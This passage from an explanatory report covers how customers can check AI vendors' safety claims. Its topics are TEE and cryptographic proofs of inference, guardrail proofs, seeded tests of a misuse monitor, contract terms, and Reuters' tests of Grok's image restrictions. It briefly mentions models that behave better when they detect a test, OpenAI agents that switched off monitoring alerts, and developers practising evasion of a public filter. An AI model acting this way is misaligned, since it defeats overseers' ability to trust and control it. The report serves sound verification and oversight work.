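The prototype's other main limit was memory. To fit the model into the TEE, the researchers stored its weights less precisely. The reduced model scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the fuller version on a GPU. The design lets a developer audit the reduced model and serve the fuller one, with the signed record as evidence that the two are related. A customer should treat the audit result as an estimate for the served model, because the two may also differ in how often they refuse harmful requests.

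Users also have to trust the TEE's manufacturer, and researchers have broken several kinds of TEE. Running the audit on hardware from several manufacturers would make a false result harder to produce, but it would also give a thief more chances to steal the model, since breaking one TEE would be enough. The TEE will also sign a misleading result if the questions are too easy, or if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves better than usual.

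### Proving that a filter ran

A customer may care less about a past test than about whether a safeguard checked the answer on the screen. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built a system that supplies this evidence. The developer of an AI agent puts a public safety filter, or guardrail, inside a TEE. The agent's private instructions go in as well, and every request and answer passes through the filter's program. For each answer, the TEE signs two values:

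*m* = Hash(program, including the filter)

*d* = Hash(request, answer)

The user checks that the signature comes from genuine hardware, that *m* matches the hash of the public program, and that *d* matches the conversation. In simulated attacks, the researchers altered the filter, the signed report or the answer, and the check caught every change. The filter and the agent each took about 25% to 38% longer in the TEE, and signing added a tenth of a second. The server cost 18.5 times as much, but still only 19 cents an hour.

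This is unusually strong evidence that a control operated. A SOC 2 auditor might check 25 cases from a year, but here a customer could check every answer. It doesn't show that the control was well designed. One of Jin and colleagues' filters, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of the unsafe messages in their test, and a vendor could supply a valid proof with an answer that the filter had wrongly let through. Because the filter is public, a dishonest developer could also practise getting past it. Jin and colleagues warn that nobody should advertise their system as "proof of safety".

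The proof also covers only what runs inside the TEE. In the experiments, the program sent messages to outside companies' servers, which ran the AI models, including Llama Guard. The signature proved that the program had followed its instructions for calling those servers, but the user still had to trust the companies to run the right models.

### Replacing trust in hardware with mathematics

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone check that a statement is true without seeing the private information behind it. An AI vendor would first publish a commitment, which works like a hash and fixes the model's weights without disclosing them. The vendor could then prove that those weights produced a given answer. The customer would not need to trust a chip maker, because the guarantee depends on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

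Until recently, cryptographic proofs of a model's output took too long to be practical. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that needed 2,646 seconds to prove one token from a 7-billion-parameter model. It also cites an estimate that another system, zkLLM, would need 18 days to prove a 2,000-token reply from a 13-billion-parameter model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM takes 388 seconds for one run of a 7-billion-parameter model. It proposes an alternative that takes milliseconds, but the proof covers only a path through the network and reveals the weights along it.

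Two systems published in November 2026 are far more practical. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces FlashProve, which could show a customer that a routing service or an attacker had not substituted another model. It works with Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system for models with about 30 billion parameters.

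| | FlashProve | Sable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost compared with running the model normally | About 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Longest text tested | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| What a proof covers | One new token by default | The whole reply |
| Size of a typical proof | About 19 MB | About 141 MB |
| Time to check a typical proof | About 17 seconds | About 19 seconds |
| Keeps the weights secret | Yes | No |

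The cost figures are not directly comparable, because the researchers used different models and hardware. Each Sable proof reveals a little about the model, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a private model's weights. Sable therefore suits models whose weights are already public. FlashProve can also check every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard than it applies to a single token.

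Both systems require the vendor to serve a version of the model that uses only whole-number arithmetic, because the rounding in ordinary AI arithmetic can vary between machines. In Solberg's main test, this version chose the same next token as the original model 86.3% of the time. Safety test results for the original would therefore not automatically apply to the version customers used.

Anthropic's team also checked FlashProve's underlying mathematics with Lean, a program that verifies proofs. But Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the working code all match, so someone still has to compare them by hand.

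Sable's proof costs about 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. A bank might pay that for a loan decision, but a chatbot company would not pay it for every conversation. A vendor could instead prove a random sample of answers, which the customer would choose after the vendor had given them. Proving one in a thousand would add about 5% to the computing cost. By the rule of three, if 300 proofs all succeeded, the customer could be 95% confident that the vendor had used another model for no more than about 1% of answers. The sample would not reveal whether the vendor had switched off a filter outside the model, unless the proof also covered the filter.

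## How a buyer can check a vendor's safeguard

Few vendors can yet offer cryptographic proof that a safeguard ran, so most buyers have to read documents, ask questions and test the safeguard themselves. Suppose a bank wants to build an AI vendor's model into its customer app, and the vendor states on its website that "all conversations are monitored for misuse in real time." The bank worries that fraudsters might use the assistant to write fake messages from the bank or learn how to get past its security questions. The vendor's sentence describes a control, so it could be false, but it is too vague to check.

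### Turning one sentence into seven

The bank can ask the vendor to replace the sentence with narrower statements. The table gives invented examples.

| Subject | What the original leaves open | A statement the bank could check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models | Whether "all" includes old or customised models | Monitoring covers every model on the price list, including customised copies |
| Interfaces | Whether it works inside other companies' apps | It covers the vendor's website, its phone app and the developer interface, through which customers' own software reaches the model |
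| Share of traffic | Whether the monitor reads everything or a sample | It checks every message and every answer |
| Delay | Whether "real time" means before or after the user sees the answer | It raises 95% of its flags within ten seconds, but does not hold back the answer |
| Detection rate | How much misuse it misses | It flags at least 90% of an agreed set of test cases and at most 1% of harmless conversations |
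| Human review | Whether anybody looks at the flags | A trained person reviews every flag within four hours, day or night |
| Off switch | Who can stop it, and whether customers would know | Only two managers acting together can switch it off, and the vendor tells customers within a day |

The buyer and vendor also have to agree on what counts as misuse. The vendor may be looking for people who want to build weapons, and its monitor may not flag a polite request to write a text message that appears to come from a bank.

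The vendor may reply with a weaker claim, for example that it checks a random tenth of conversations. The bank then knows about this limit before running any test. Checking a tenth can still be worthwhile against persistent offenders, since if a fraudster holds 30 conversations, there is a 96% chance that the monitor will read at least one. Someone who misuses the assistant only once will probably not be caught.

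### Documents and interviews

NIST Special Publication 800-53A, *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems*, provides procedures for assessing these controls, which organisations can adapt to their own needs. It defines three methods. Assessors **examine** documents, mechanisms or activities, **interview** the people involved, and **test** the control by exercising it under specified conditions and comparing the actual result with the expected one. They also choose a depth and a coverage for each method, meaning roughly how closely to look and how much to look at.

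For the monitoring claim, the bank could ask to examine:

- a list of the vendor's models and interfaces, showing where monitoring is on, which the bank can compare with the price list
- the monitor's log for a day the bank picks, without customers' words, showing how many conversations took place, how many the monitor checked and when it raised each flag
- six months of changes to the monitor's settings, with the name of whoever made each one
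- the vendor's own test results, including false alarms.

A trial makes the log much more useful, because the bank can count its own conversations. If its app sent 4,210 conversations and the monitor's log for the bank's account shows 3,790, the monitor skipped about a tenth of them. A SOC 2 report or an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may also help if the auditor looked at this control and the scope includes the developer interface.

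Interviews show whether people do what the documents describe. The bank should ask to speak to the engineer who turns on monitoring when a new model launches and to someone who reviews flags, since a salesperson may know only what is on the website. It should ask them for specifics, such as what the last serious flag was and what they did about it, what happens to flags at three in the morning, and when somebody last sent a harmless test alert to check that alerts still arrive. OpenAI's own agents have switched off such alerts, so the engineer may sincerely believe that a monitor is working when it isn't.

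An interview is often most useful when it contradicts the written procedure. If the procedure requires a person to review every flag, but the reviewer mentions that the queue empties automatically each midnight, the bank has found a problem that neither source would have revealed alone.

### What a refusal shows

A vendor may have a good reason to refuse a bank's request, so a refusal doesn't show that the control is missing. Disclosing the exact rules that trigger a flag would help a fraudster avoid them, and full conversation logs contain other customers' private business. A large vendor may also decline to put an engineer on the phone for a small account because it has thousands of them.

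None of those reasons justifies withholding a list of monitored interfaces. The list would hardly help an attacker, and a vendor that runs the control should already have it. If the vendor won't supply it, the most likely explanations are that coverage has gaps or that nobody at the vendor has checked the coverage, and either should worry the bank.

The bank can also ask for something less intrusive, such as viewing the log over a shared screen without keeping a copy, or a signed letter from an auditor who has seen the detection rules. If the vendor refuses every version of the request, including a test on the bank's own account, the bank has only the vendor's word. It should then plan as if the control might not exist, for instance by adding its own monitor or keeping the assistant away from anything involving payments.

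### A test with 100 planted cases

In a seeded test, the tester plants cases whose correct results are already agreed. The bank writes 100 conversations that the monitor should flag and sends them through its own app over two weeks, mixed with ordinary traffic. The bank needs permission first, because a vendor may suspend an account that keeps asking for help with fraud. One person at the vendor should know about the test, but the staff who run the monitor should not know the dates.

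Suppose the monitor flags 92 of the 100. The bank's best estimate of the detection rate is 92%, but another 100 cases of the same kind might have given 89 or 95. The usual way to express this uncertainty is a 95% interval, which contains the true rates that fit the result reasonably well. One good method, the Wilson interval, finds the two values of *p* that solve

|0.92 − *p*| = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/100).

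The solutions are about 85% and 96%. If the true rate were 85%, the bank would expect 85 flags, give or take 7, so 92 would be about the most that chance could easily produce. If the true rate were 96%, it would expect 96, give or take 4, so 92 would be about the fewest. A vendor's claim to catch 95% falls between the two rates, so the result doesn't disprove it. If the monitor had flagged 920 of 1,000 cases, the interval would be about 90% to 94%, and the claim would look wrong.

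The interval accounts only for chance variation, and it applies only to cases like those the bank wrote. If all 100 were blunt requests in English, the test gives no information about requests in Polish or a fraud spread over ten innocent-looking messages. Fraudsters also try again after being blocked. If each attempt had an independent 8% chance of slipping through, a fraudster would have a better than even chance of succeeding within nine attempts, unless the vendor acted on the earlier flags.

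A score of 92 could also mean either that the monitor reads everything but fails to recognise 8% of the cases, or that it recognises every case it reads but reads only 92% of the traffic. The bank can find out which by sending the eight missed cases again. If random sampling caused the misses, the monitor should flag about seven of the eight. If the wording caused them, it will probably miss most of them again. When the bank tests several interfaces, it should also count the results for each one separately, because an overall 92 could combine perfect scores on three interfaces with 17 out of 25 on the fourth, which might be the one the bank uses.

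The bank measures delay by comparing the time it sent each message with the time of the flag. Human review is harder to test directly, but the bank can use arithmetic to check whether the vendor's claim is plausible. Suppose the bank's assistant handles 100,000 conversations a day, ten of them fraudulent, and the monitor flags 92% of the fraudulent ones and 1% of the rest. It will raise about 1,009 flags a day, of which about nine will be real fraud. At two minutes each, reviewing a day's flags would take nearly 34 hours, so a vendor with only one reviewer on duty at a time cannot be reading them all, even around the clock.

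The bank should therefore plant harmless conversations too, including tricky ones such as a customer asking how to recognise a fake message. A hundred harmless conversations are too few to confirm a false alarm rate of 1%, because even if the monitor flagged none of them, the rate could be as high as 3%, by the rule of three.

### Reuters and Grok: a limit on one interface

Outsiders have run similar tests on publicly available products. On 14 January 2026, after people around the world objected to AI images that undressed women and children, Elon Musk's social network X announced restrictions on Grok, the chatbot from his company xAI. According to Kapoor (2026), in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, the restrictions were meant to stop Grok from undressing real people in images.

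Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes how nine reporters then tested Grok. They uploaded photographs of themselves and one another wearing clothes, told Grok that the people in them had not consented, and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions. The Irish Examiner's report on the same investigation, *Grok still produces sexualized images*, gives the counts. Between 14 and 16 January, Grok produced such images for 45 of 55 prompts. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had warned Grok that the subject was especially vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the images to degrade the person. On 27 and 28 January, Grok produced such images for 29 of 43 prompts.

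The later batch is better evidence because the earlier one began on the day of the announcement, when some of the restrictions may not yet have taken effect. The 95% interval for the later batch's failure rate is about 53% to 80%, so the safeguard failed more often than not for prompts like these. The drop in the failure rate from 82% to 67% may mean that xAI improved something, but chance or a different mix of prompts could also explain it. X and xAI did not answer Reuters' detailed questions or say whether they had changed anything between the two batches, and xAI repeatedly replied "Legacy Media Lies".

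X's announcement may still have been accurate, read narrowly. The restrictions covered Grok's public posts on X and unspecified places where such images are illegal, and Reuters found that Grok's public account was no longer producing them in the same numbers. But the chatbot kept making them in private conversations. A reader who knew only that Grok had new limits could easily have assumed they applied everywhere, and the interface row in the bank's table guards against that mistake. xAI could easily have explained which interfaces it had restricted, but it declined to answer.

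Buyers can copy several features of this test. The reporters used their own faces, so the pictures humiliated no one without their consent. They also gave the same or nearly the same prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama, which all declined every time. Those refusals show that chatbots can reliably recognise such requests.

Grok produced no sexualised image for 24 of the 98 prompts, but it replied that the request was inappropriate in only seven of those cases. Other prompts produced no response, a generic error message or pictures of different, apparently invented people. A tester who counted all 24 as refusals might mistake a server fault for a working safeguard. The bank should decide how to count error messages before it runs its own test.

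### Did the testers use the wrong interface?

The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a much larger test before the American elections of November 2026. Its researchers asked seven AI products common questions drawn from Google's autocomplete suggestions. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports that 13.9% of a sample of October answers about how to vote were inaccurate or out of date, and that 5.9% could have caused a voter to miss a deadline or make a similar mistake. One in three of the voting answers from Anthropic's Claude was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four from Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten from ChatGPT.

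Anthropic objected that a nonprofit had run part of its test through Anthropic's developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (November 2026). The nonprofit replied that it had got similar results on the web interface.

If the reply is right, it removes most of the objection. The best way to settle this would be to put the same questions to both interfaces on the same days and publish the two error rates. An earlier group of election testers also used developer interfaces and acknowledged in the Los Angeles Times' *AI doesn't have all the answers* (2024) that the answers from these interfaces don't always match those on the chatbots' websites. They argued that the test was still informative because many other services run on the same interfaces.

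Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) supports part of the company's objection. It says that when users of the Claude.ai website ask about registration, polling places or election dates, a banner directs them to a nonpartisan voting resource. Anthropic also adds its standing instructions on political neutrality to every Claude.ai conversation. Someone who reaches the model through the developer interface wouldn't see the banner. But a banner doesn't correct a wrong date in the answer beneath it, so its absence can't explain why the answers were wrong. Web search might explain more, because without it Claude doesn't automatically know about recent events.

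Anthropic's published scores could also falsely reassure a careless reader. The company reported that two of its models responded appropriately to 100% and 99.8% of 600 election prompts, which meant refusing the harmful half and helping with the legitimate half. In a separate test, the models searched the web for 92% and 95% of questions about the midterms, and the company concluded that users were consistently getting up-to-date information. But a model can search and still answer incorrectly, so it could score very well on both tests and give a third of voters the wrong deadline.

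For the bank, Anthropic's objection is more worrying than the error rate. If some safeguards work only on a vendor's own website, a company that builds its own app on the developer interface doesn't get them. Anthropic calls its misuse detection "always-on" but doesn't specify which interfaces it covers, so a customer would have to ask. The bank should run its seeded test through the app its customers will use, with the same settings, because the vendor's website may have safeguards that the app lacks.

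### Keeping the statements true after signing

A successful test shows how the monitor worked during those two weeks. The vendor could change it the following month, so the bank needs the contract to cover later changes.

| Term | What it could provide for the monitoring claim |
| --- | --- |
| Warranty | The vendor guarantees that the rewritten statements are true at signing and will stay true |
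| Notice of changes | The vendor gives 30 days' warning of any change that would make a statement untrue |
| Right to test | The bank may run two seeded tests a year, and another after a major change, without risking its account |
| Incident notice | The vendor tells the bank within 24 hours if monitoring stops for more than an hour |
| Exit | The bank may stop using the service at once, and may leave with a refund if the vendor hasn't restored the control in 30 days |

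The warranty has to set out the statements in full, because under many software contracts the written agreement replaces everything the vendor said earlier, which may include what is on its website. The contract should also make these terms override the vendor's online terms of service, which the vendor can often change whenever it likes.

A vendor will probably refuse to guarantee that its monitor catches 90% of all misuse, which is reasonable because nobody knows how much misuse the monitor misses. The vendor can more easily guarantee a result on an agreed set of test cases. If the pass mark is 90 out of 100, a monitor that truly catches 92% of such cases would still fail about one time in six by chance. The contract could allow for this by requiring a second test before the buyer can claim a breach.

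If a vendor that updates its model every two weeks had to give notice of every change, it would send so many notices that the bank would stop reading them. Requiring notice only for changes that affect the warranted statements keeps the number down. The vendor could improve its filters freely, but would have to notify the bank before it dropped an interface or started checking only a sample.

If the vendor's 24 hours to report a failure start when it becomes aware of the failure, a vendor that never checks its monitor has no duty to report anything. The bank can guard against this by asking for an automatic test alert every day and a message if one fails to arrive.

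An exit clause would have let schools cancel their Evolv contracts as soon as they learned that the scanner missed knives. Without one, they had to rely on the FTC to negotiate a right to cancel, which covered only some of them.

Public buyers have begun to write terms like these for AI. In March 2026 the US General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for federal agencies, proposed a standard clause. GSA's draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have required contracting officers to put the clause in every contract for AI capabilities. According to *AI for Government* (2026), a guide for contractors from the law firm Crowell & Moring, the clause covered change management and performance standards, among other subjects, and would have overridden the seller's own commercial terms.

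Industry objected strongly, and in June GSA asked for comments on a narrower version. That version applies only to large language models, the kind behind chatbots, and, as its new title suggests, is mainly about safeguarding data. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), sellers gained an exception for trade secrets in the documents they must supply, and the right to written notice and a chance to fix a problem before the government ends a contract for cause.

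Both concessions are reasonable, and the bank may have to make similar ones. It can let the vendor keep its detection rules secret as long as the bank can still test the monitor from outside. It can also give the vendor 30 days to repair a fault, as long as it can switch the assistant off and stop paying for it in the meantime. GSA buys for one of the largest customers in the world and still had to rewrite its clause, so a single bank should decide in advance which terms it would give up. The right to test should probably be the last to go, because without it the bank may never find out that the vendor has broken the other terms.

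### Buyers without bargaining power

A dental practice or a small charity can't negotiate any of this. It has to accept the standard terms and can't reach anyone at the vendor, but it can still take several useful steps.

A buyer can run a small test. Twenty cases take an afternoon, and if the monitor or filter misses most of them, the buyer has learned enough to consider other vendors. A good result is weaker evidence, because a safeguard that catches 20 out of 20 could still be missing about 14% of such cases. A trade association could get stronger evidence by asking 20 members to run 20 different cases each, which would give 400 results with little work for each member. Members should first read the vendor's usage policy and either stick to cases it allows or ask for permission.

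Some safeguards produce nothing a customer can see. If a vendor's monitoring system sends flags only to the vendor's staff, a small buyer can't tell whether its test cases raised any. The buyer can test whether the model refuses a request, but to check the monitoring it has to rely on outsiders who have had more access.

A buyer can compare products without any vendor's cooperation. The Reuters reporters put similar prompts to four chatbots, and a charity could do the same with questions its own clients ask. It can also look for tests others have published and check that those tests used the interface the charity plans to use.

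A buyer can also email the vendor a specific question, such as "Does your misuse monitoring cover the developer interface, and does it check every conversation?" A clear yes is a statement of fact, and the buyer should keep it. If it turns out to be false, it will be much better evidence for a complaint to a consumer protection agency than the slogan on the vendor's website. If the reply only repeats the slogan, the buyer has a reason to assume less protection.

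Buyers can copy public contract terms for free, even if they can't make a vendor accept them. The European Union's model clauses for public buyers of AI, revised in March 2025, include a shorter version for systems that are not high-risk, which a small organisation could use as a list of questions for the vendor. The organisation may also be able to buy through a larger body, such as a school district or purchasing group, that has already negotiated better terms.

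A monthly subscription can substitute for an exit clause. It usually costs more per month than an annual one, but a customer who learns in March that the vendor has stopped monitoring can leave in April.

Finally, a small buyer can arrange its work so that less depends on the vendor's claim. A dental practice, for example, could let an AI assistant draft replies to patients and have a receptionist read each one before it is sent. The receptionist will miss some mistakes, especially on a busy day, but the practice can see for itself whether she is reading the replies.
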